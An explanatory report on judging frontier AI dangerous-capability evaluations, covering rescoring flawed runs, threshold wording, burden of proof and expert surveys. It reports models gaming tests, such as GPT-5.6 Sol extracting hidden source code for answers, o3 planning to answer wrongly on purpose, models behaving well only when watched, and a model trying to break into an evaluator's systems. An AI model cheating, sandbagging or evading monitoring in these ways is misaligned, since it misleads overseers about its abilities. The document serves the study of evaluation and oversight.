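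Some runs don't fit any label well. AISI once set a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The model failed the task, but someone assessing its hacking ability would be wrong to discard the transcript.

When assessors can fix a fault that distorts a result, they should fix it and run the task again. They can install the missing tool, correct the answer key, remove the leaked solution, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They should exclude a task only if they can't fix the fault, because exclusion shrinks the sample and may make the remaining set of tasks easier or harder. If they are comparing several models, they have to make the same changes for all of them.

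Fixing a test can introduce new errors. Cutting off the internet stops a model from finding solutions online, but real attackers have the internet, so the score may be too low. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its hacking tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. Another evaluator might reasonably allow more or less access.

**Rescoring and reporting.** In the earlier example, the developer had promised safeguards if its model solved 50% of a set of 200 tasks, and the model solved 80, or 40%. Suppose a review finds that 10 of the 80 successes used leaked answers, and that 20 of the 120 failures were refusals and another 10 were on broken tasks. The results of those 40 runs mean little, and the remaining 160 runs include 70 genuine successes.

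If the assessors count all 40 as failures, the score is 70 out of 200, or 35%. If they discard them, it is 70 out of 160, or 44%. If they count them all as successes, it is 110 out of 200, or 55%, which is above the 50% trigger. This last figure is an upper limit and probably far too high. If it had been below 50%, the rule-out would have held however the 40 tasks were labelled. Because it is above 50%, the assessors should repair and rerun those tasks. If the model solves 12 of them, the corrected score is 82 out of 200, or 41%.

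They should report both the 40% and the 41%, with the number of runs behind each change. Otherwise, the small net difference would hide that the review threw out an eighth of the original successes. As with the stopping point, they should say when they chose the rule for counting doubtful runs.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can run. METR estimates the horizon from success rates on tasks of different lengths, so a strong model's estimate depends heavily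 on the longest tasks.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
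| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. That is plausible when a model cheats because it is stuck, but a model that takes a shortcut on a task it could have done properly loses credit for an ability it has. This strictness suits a comparison of products. In a dangerous-capability assessment, however, the rule is the least cautious of the three, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do.

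Discarding the attempts assumes that, if the model hadn't cheated, they would have turned out like its honest attempts at similar tasks. If the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and raises the estimate. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

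Reading out a hidden answer does not demonstrate the ability the task was supposed to test, but counting the attempts as successes assumes that such a shortcut does. Counting them this way also produces a figure well beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because they depended so heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them. Even the lowest figure could be too high, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures. Readers who saw only the standard figure of 11.3 hours could easily have missed these problems. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed, that figure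 was unremarkable, putting Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is what an assessor most needs to rule out. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the long tasks would provide better evidence than any rule for counting the old runs.

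### When a model may recognize the test

Reviewers can repair a broken task, but a low score still supports ruling out a dangerous capability only if the model was trying to succeed. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. High scores are less of a problem because, once assessors have excluded cheating, they show that the model can do the task.

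Evaluation awareness and sandbagging weaken different kinds of evidence. A model that recognizes a capability test may still do its best, so its score misleads only if it also sandbags, or deliberately holds back. In tests of conduct, awareness alone can make the results misleading, because the model may behave well only while it believes someone is watching. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an outside organization, measured low rates of deception but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested had affected them. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but saw the behavior as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

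Reviewers have occasionally caught a model planning to underperform. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore deliberately answer incorrectly. Reviewers caught this because o3 wrote down its plan, but models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a transcript with no such plan is only weak evidence that the model tried.

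Anthropic concedes much of this in the Risk Report it published on August 14, 2026 (the date is from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that its measurements of this are imperfect. It accepts that a model could sandbag a dangerous-capability test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by building them from records of real internal work. It also intends to maintain arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment.

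An assessor can ask a developer for several kinds of independent evidence. The most useful is probably a record of what the model does in ordinary work, where it has less reason to think anyone is testing it. The developer should have to explain any mismatch with the test scores, like the one that led OpenAI to suspect the ARC-AGI-3 harness. When METR studied models inside four companies, it obtained private reports of incidents and information on how staff used the models (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR also had access to Sol's raw written reasoning. An assessor should ask whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because such training could teach it to leave out whatever would cause concern. OpenAI had avoided such training with Sol.

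Sol cheated and concealed things fairly overtly, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This inference is reasonable for misconduct that leaves visible traces, but a company that catches overt cheating could still miss sandbagging, which may look just like an honest failure. METR acknowledges that tests run shortly before release cannot settle whether models are getting better behaved or better at evading monitoring. To settle that, outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which few assessors have.

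## Reading unclear results against a capability threshold

After reviewers have corrected a score, assessors must still decide whether it puts the model above or below the capability threshold. Some results are so far from the threshold that nobody would dispute the decision, but frontier models now often score close to it. Developers also define most thresholds by describing capabilities that no test measures directly.

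### Words that no test settles

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise now needed to develop new ones. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could do everything from designing the agent to releasing it, without having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

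Anthropic defines some of these terms more precisely in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs. The small number of specialists might be a few hundred. A novel weapon counts if it could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Assessors still have a good deal to interpret.

| Wording | What a test can measure | What assessors still have to judge |
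|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | How much more often novices succeed with the model than without it | How large a difference counts, and what the novices without the model should be allowed to use |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | How people with particular degrees perform | Whether a computer science graduate counts as well as a biology graduate |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Whether people complete a harmless stand-in | Whether the same skill applied to a real agent could kill very large numbers of people |
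| "functionally substitute" | How the model compares with specialists on chosen tasks | Whether a team that had the model could really do without the specialist |

Suppose 10% of novices complete a safe version of the work without the model and 15% complete it with the model. One assessor may call this 50% increase significant, while another may point out that 85% of novices with the model still failed. Testing more participants would make both percentages more precise, but the two assessors would still disagree.

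Assessors may also disagree about what to compare the model with. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It gives no such baseline for non-novel weapons. If assessors compare each new model with the models already available, they may never find a significant change. Yet four successive models that each raise novices' success by a fifth would together roughly double it.

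"Functionally substitute" is even harder to interpret. A model might match the specialists at designing an agent but fail at formulation, which means turning the agent into something an attacker can store and spread. On a strict reading, this model is below the threshold because Anthropic's description covers the whole process. But if the team's own scientists could handle formulation, the model has removed the only barrier they faced, so on a practical reading it is above the threshold.

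Before seeing any results, assessors can prepare for a vaguely worded threshold by writing down the strictest and most lenient readings that a reasonable colleague would accept, and working out what result would cross the threshold under each. If the actual result falls on the same side under both readings, the vague wording doesn't affect the conclusion. If it crosses the threshold under only one, they have to make a judgment call, and they should record which reading they chose and why.

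### Who has to prove what

A rule-in is the conclusion that the model is above the threshold, the opposite of a rule-out. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, assessors can say only that they cannot rule out the capability, and what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof.

If a company promises safeguards unless it can show that its model is below the threshold, the company has the burden of proof, and an unclear result keeps the safeguards on. If it promises safeguards only once somebody has shown that the model is above the threshold, the burden falls on whoever wants restrictions, and the same unclear result lets the company release the model without safeguards.

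There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the staff and the internal records, and may be unable to reverse a mistaken release. But assessors can never completely prove that an ability is absent, so a developer required to do so would have to keep safeguards on every model forever. To rule out an ability in practice, assessors therefore need a stated standard of proof, such as a less than 5% chance that the model is above the threshold.

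Anthropic has described being caught between these burdens in biology, in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. The company put the burden on itself and added safeguards. To persuade governments and other companies to act, however, it had to show that the risk was high, and its uncertainty weakened that case.

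Anthropic could afford to be cautious because it could build the safeguards at reasonable cost. At higher levels the safeguards may cost too much, and a company would then have a strong incentive to find that its model is still below the line. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this incentive was one of the company's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

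Readers also learn very little from "cannot rule out" about how likely the capability is. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" its thresholds for cyberattack and biological information. A model can approach a threshold without crossing it, so this is a weaker claim than OpenAI's about Astra. Neither company gave a probability. An assessor could write "cannot rule out" whether they thought the chance was 6% or 60%.

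### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went from saying it "cannot rule out" a capability to ruling it in within four weeks. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It cited expert opinion and several days of internal evaluations but gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described the finding as preliminary and noted that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

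OpenAI acted on the finding anyway. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. The company therefore accepted the burden of proof for these internal controls.

Over the following weeks, outsiders learned much about the safeguards but little about the capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) mentions "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. It describes a two-week pause in some training, tighter isolation of research computers and wider monitoring, but includes no new cybersecurity test results. The evidence came with the designation on September 1 and, in more detail, with the model's release two days later.

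Part of that evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

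The most relevant evidence came from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser or operating system, and standard research tools. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realized that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

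OpenAI concluded that the evidence taken together met the Critical threshold. A model can meet this threshold under either of two conditions. One is that it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The other, which OpenAI's explanation follows, concerns attacks on many hardened critical systems without human intervention. However, the explanation refers to "well-protected systems" rather than hardened critical ones. OpenAI also did not say how many systems count as "many", or whether asking Astra to try again on the public version of the browser was human intervention. That request seems minor, since the experts supplied no technical ideas, but a strict reader could count it as human intervention.

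Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, make the word "hardened" harder to apply. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date phone. But it did not succeed against any "fully hardened" target, and it solved none of the challenges Irregular rated Elite, its highest difficulty level.

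There were only seven Elite challenges, so this failure is weak evidence. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. The difficulty labels are predictions and may be unreliable, since both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Irregular also tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and let up to 64 copies work together.

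A convincing success is also stronger evidence than a failure, because Astra may have failed elsewhere because of the time, the tools or the target. The designation was reasonable on the published evidence, although the evidence for "many" hardened systems comes from a small number of them. Outsiders can't check the most important results, because OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details to protect people who still use the vulnerable versions.

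### A laboratory trial with two readings

Even a large and careful experiment can leave assessors unable to rule a capability in or out. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on laboratory work. Anthropic had supported the trial, hoping for better evidence than its quick tests could provide. The 153 participants attempted a series of biology tasks, 77 with models from mid-2025 and 76 without. Four of those with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

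The trial can be read as reassuring because the models did not help more people finish. If they had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about 25 people in that group should have completed the sequence, but only four did. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models on similar novices. It also suggests that assessors should be careful about inferring laboratory skill from written tests, which models of that period already did well on.

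But nine successes are too few to rule out a smaller effect that might still matter. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to about 6 points better. At the top of that range, the models would nearly double the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

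Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks to estimate the effect on a typical single task. They estimated that people with the models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

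Suppose the true figure is 1.4, and a weapon requires three such tasks, with a novice's success at each independent of the others. The chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, which someone could call significant help. The planned comparison shows no sign of such compounding, but it had too few successes to rule it out. And if novices had almost no chance to begin with, 2.7 times that chance would still be very small.

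The interval in this trial includes both zero effect and effects that many people would call significant. The trial is therefore not enough for a company to drop its safeguards if it must first rule out significant help, or for a regulator to impose safeguards if it must first show significant help.

The trial also did not test any newer model. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. By September 2026, Astra had the highest score yet on a virology test run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It also scored 48% on OpenAI's questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, above OpenAI's threshold of 36%, the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. These results don't show that Astra would help novices more than the tested models did, since the trial gives reason to doubt that written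 scores predict success in the laboratory. But assessors can't use the trial to rule out dangerous capabilities in Astra. At most, it gives them a starting estimate, which they have to raise for each improvement since mid-2025.

### How much a quiet test should reassure

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a starting estimate should move. Suppose assessors think before testing that there is a 20% chance that their model is above the threshold. Their test raises an alarm for 80% of models that are above it. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of models that are below it. For 1,000 models like this one, they would expect these results:

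| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Below the threshold | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the test doesn't flag the model, the model is one of the 760, of which 40 are above the threshold. The chance that it is above the threshold has fallen from 20% to 40/760, or 5.3%, which is slightly too high to meet the 5% standard suggested earlier.

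Now suppose that, because of poor elicitation, the test catches only 40% of the models above the threshold. It misses 120 of them instead of 40, so a model with a negative result has a 120/840, or 14.3%, chance of being above the threshold. A negative result would look the same to the assessors in both cases. If they believed they had the better test, they would underestimate the remaining risk by almost two-thirds.

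An alarm isn't conclusive either. Of the 240 models that set off the better test, 160 are above the threshold, so a model that sets it off has a 67% chance of being above. That justifies precautions and more testing, but most people would want stronger evidence before concluding that a model is above the threshold.

A second negative result would greatly lower the risk that a model is above the threshold if the two tests' errors were independent. With the same error rates, 656 models would test negative twice, and 8 of them (1.2%) would be above the threshold. But if both tests used the same poor scaffold, the second would probably miss the same models as the first, and the risk would stay near 5%. Assessors with time for another test should therefore choose one that could fail for different reasons.

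Tests also miss more of the models that are only slightly above the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models testing mathematically, placing dangerous abilities on a single scale and taking the highest level that the tests detect as the estimate. That estimate can be too low but never too high, because the analysis leaves out false alarms. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting that a model is above the threshold is 1 − exp(−*kd*), where *d* is its distance above the threshold and *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. A model exactly at the threshold has no chance of detection. If the tests detect 80% of models at a certain distance above it, they detect 55% at half that distance and 33% at a quarter of it. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an assessor worried about a model just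 over the threshold.

Whether 5.3% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be ten times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The negative result from the better test would justify leaving them off, but the one from the weaker test would not. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards were thirty times as bad, the cutoff would be 3.2% and neither result would justify leaving them off.

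In a real assessment, nobody knows these inputs. Assessors have no collection of models with known abilities on which to measure how often a test fails. The 20% is a judgment, and a colleague who started at 50% would end at 18% after the same test result. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the verdict can use it to find out whether they differ over the starting estimate, the quality of the test or how serious a mistake would be.

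### Fixed triggers and argued cases

Testers can limit this judgment by choosing a threshold score before testing and basing the conclusion on it. OpenAI partly does this in biology. In one of its tests for Critical capability, a model predicts how mutations change the activity of a human protein and is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" of 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40. On another test, about which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, the threshold was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI says setting these thresholds is difficult, and it based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

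Setting a threshold in advance protects mainly against motivated reasoning. If a model scored 0.62 a week before its planned release, people who had worked on it for a year could easily persuade themselves that the threshold should have been 0.70. Publishing the threshold makes such a change visible. It also lets outsiders check the verdict without access to the company's deliberations, and gives staff who want to delay the release something to cite besides their own opinion.

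A score is reliable only if the test is sound. In an earlier test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0%, below Sol's 7.6%, although picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. The fixed rule puts Astra well below the threshold, but a score so far below chance suggests a problem with the test. OpenAI retired it, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that exactly one answer was correct.

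In cybersecurity, two plausible triggers would have led to opposite verdicts on Astra. A company that had committed to using any score on ExploitBench as its trigger would have had to call the model Critical, partly because Astra had memorized flaws in training. If the trigger had been a single success on Irregular's Elite challenges, the company would have had to call the model safe. OpenAI needed its experts to decide which evidence was closer to the definition of Critical.

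Anthropic started moving away from fixed triggers before 2026. According to its change log, in October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests set in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped a rule that its assessors should leave a sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict the right size. Anthropic had once treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. By 2024 it had decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't require those safeguards, and it made reaching that level a reason for further testing instead.

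In February 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped defining lists of safeguards for future capability levels, which it had come to see as "overly rigid". It now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic explained that its preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Models had clearly approached the thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It also cited slow government action, and safeguards at the higher levels that no company could achieve alone.

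At the same time, Anthropic withdrew the public commitment stated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version requires delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, though the company says it might pause in other cases. Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

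Critics have good reason to see this as more than a technical change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a policy based on flexibility and strong arguments, which the company can rewrite at any time, ultimately depends on trust. He credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They point out that a pause would have shown the public that the company took a danger seriously, while a report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They also object that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

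Williams and Freund ended up more favorable than they began. The earlier promise had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and they doubted the company would ever have paused. They prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which explain why the company decided to proceed.

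Ambiguous test results support only part of what Anthropic did. They are a good reason to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold instead of relying on a benchmark score, but a much weaker reason to relax what happens once everyone agrees that it has. Relaxing that depends on the argument about competition, which would be just as strong or weak if the tests were perfect. Someone can therefore accept that crossings should be decided by argument and still want Anthropic to restore its old promise.

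Argued cases have their own weakness, because a capable team can usually make a respectable argument for the conclusion it wants. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the overall picture. He sees these assessments spreading through the industry, and he thinks they work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He finds the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none of them will commit to anything.

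A developer could keep much of the protection of a fixed number without letting that number decide whether a model is above the threshold. Before testing, it would publish a trigger for each important test, the standard of proof for concluding that a model is below the threshold, and how it interprets the threshold's vague words. If the model crossed a trigger, the developer would have to treat it as above the threshold until outside reviewers had accepted a written argument that it was not. If the model crossed none, the developer would still have to argue that it was below the threshold, because the tests might have been too weak. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain why Astra's ExploitBench score did not put it above the threshold, and the model's failure on the Elite challenges would not have been enough to show that it was below.

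The developer would also need a rule for changing the threshold. Revisions like Anthropic's in May and July 2026 can be justified, but an outsider can't easily distinguish a better definition from a more convenient one. If a developer changes the wording while it is assessing a model, it should report its verdict under both the old and new wording.

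## Relying on expert opinion when the tests no longer discriminate

Once a model passes most of the tests for a capability, developers need other evidence to argue that it is still below the threshold. That evidence is often the opinion of people who have worked with the model. Anthropic was in this position in February 2026, when it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research.

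At that time, a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

### What the tests could still show

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the document on testing that accompanied the release, gives results for two sets of research tasks. In one, the model had to improve machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make one piece of low-level code run 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The other set included scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. The person who designed these tasks chose a cutoff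 score of 0.6 by judgment, and Anthropic was confident that any model scoring below it was under the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

A few tests were still too hard for the model. For example, when it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, the result passed 66% of the more complex checks, short of the 90% target. But Anthropic considered most of the tests saturated and planned to stop using them.

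As with Anthropic's quick biology tests, passing the tasks didn't show that the model was above the threshold. They have clear goals and would take a person hours or days, while a researcher has to manage vaguely defined projects for weeks.

### The survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this one included people from general research and infrastructure, because the heaviest users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. It didn't decide in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold, but it expected a model that had crossed it to get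 many, from most parts of the company.

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Several of the five people who gave the more worrying answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere; some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic summarized the result by saying that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

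The respondents' comments are more informative than the count because they identify specific weaknesses that other people can check. They thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and could sometimes finish a week's worth in under a day with some help, but that it was bad at managing ambiguous projects, revising its plans when it learned something new, and keeping track of large codebases. Anthropic had some independent support for these criticisms. In its records of how staff used the model, it found a significant number of real tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

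Anthropic acknowledged that its case was weak, calling the conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". It expected that models would probably cross the threshold in the near future. It also wrote the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, saying it did not want to rely only on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. With that report already written, a mistaken conclusion would do less harm.

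### METR's objections

In May 2026, METR published an outside review of this part of the Risk Report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Several of its objections concern the design of the survey, and METR rated two of these as significant, meaning that they made the claim meaningfully less certain.

One problem was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is far above the 5% standard of proof suggested earlier, and even further above "very low".

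The other significant objection was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR had run randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, which made it doubt that the respondents were calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. It especially doubted that they could estimate the best performance anyone could get from a model they had barely used. The main question required such an estimate, because respondents had to predict what three months of work on scaffolds and tools would achieve. On the code-speed task, one experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the model's result, and someone who had used only the standard tools might easily have missed this.

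The survey's productivity figures give some reason to share METR's doubt. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their output by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Their jobs differ, so some of this spread is probably real. But an earlier survey of power users had found the same median for the weaker Opus 4.5, and a higher mean (over three times normal output, compared with about two and a half times for Opus 4.6). Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that wunan reposted on LessWrong, suspected that those earlier estimates were inflated. Anthropic also changed the kind of people it surveyed, so comparing the two results can't show whether the newer model helped more.

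METR considered three other weaknesses in the survey to be minor. The first was its framing. The safety level in question was in the title, and employees read in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input to ruling it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which employees could have taken as a hint about the answer the company expected.

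METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, who might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But even if nobody felt pressured, the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the question or changed their minds on reflection, but nobody asked them. Since the follow-up reduced the number of worrying answers from five to zero, "minor" seems a lenient rating.

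The small sample is easier to excuse. If 18% of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time, so the survey doesn't rule out a sizeable minority with that view. Asking 150 people would give a more precise estimate of its size, but it wouldn't help if they all had the same mistaken impression of what a better scaffold could do.

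METR learned of the missing answer only by corresponding with Anthropic. The company explained that one of the five "was clearly answering something different", but this person never answered the actual question. METR therefore considered the published summary inaccurate and suggested reporting 15 answers below 50% and one non-answer. It also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, while the Risk Report omitted that word and so slightly overstated what the respondents had said. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the corrections.

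Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress enormously before it reaches that point. METR gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run every experiment and analyze the results while people only choose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of how AI systems and human experts perform in each field.

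METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had shared some unpublished material that helped, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still relied substantially on its own tests and on the model's record since release. Months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

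Nobody had that record in February, because the model had only just come out. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it gives little reason to trust the same method for the next model, which the developer will again have to judge before release. Mowshowitz took a similar view at the time in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers by Opus 5.

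### How to collect expert opinion

Assessors will need expert opinion for other capabilities too. In the same assessment, Anthropic had more than a dozen biologists and biosecurity researchers question Opus 4.6 about each stage of developing a biological weapon. The experts found that the model sped up research but was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. METR's recommendations for the staff survey would also improve this kind of exercise.

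Assessors should start with a neutral question, such as "What is the probability that this model could do the following job?", and describe the job in enough detail that two respondents will picture the same thing. The survey's title and introduction shouldn't suggest which answer would be convenient. If some respondents are likely to imagine an easier job, as some of Anthropic's apparently did, a trial run with three or four people should reveal this before it affects the results.

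Respondents should then be free to give any probability. METR would also accept fixed options if the lowest were something like "under 1%". Respondents should answer separately before discussing the question, so that a senior colleague's view doesn't influence the others' answers.

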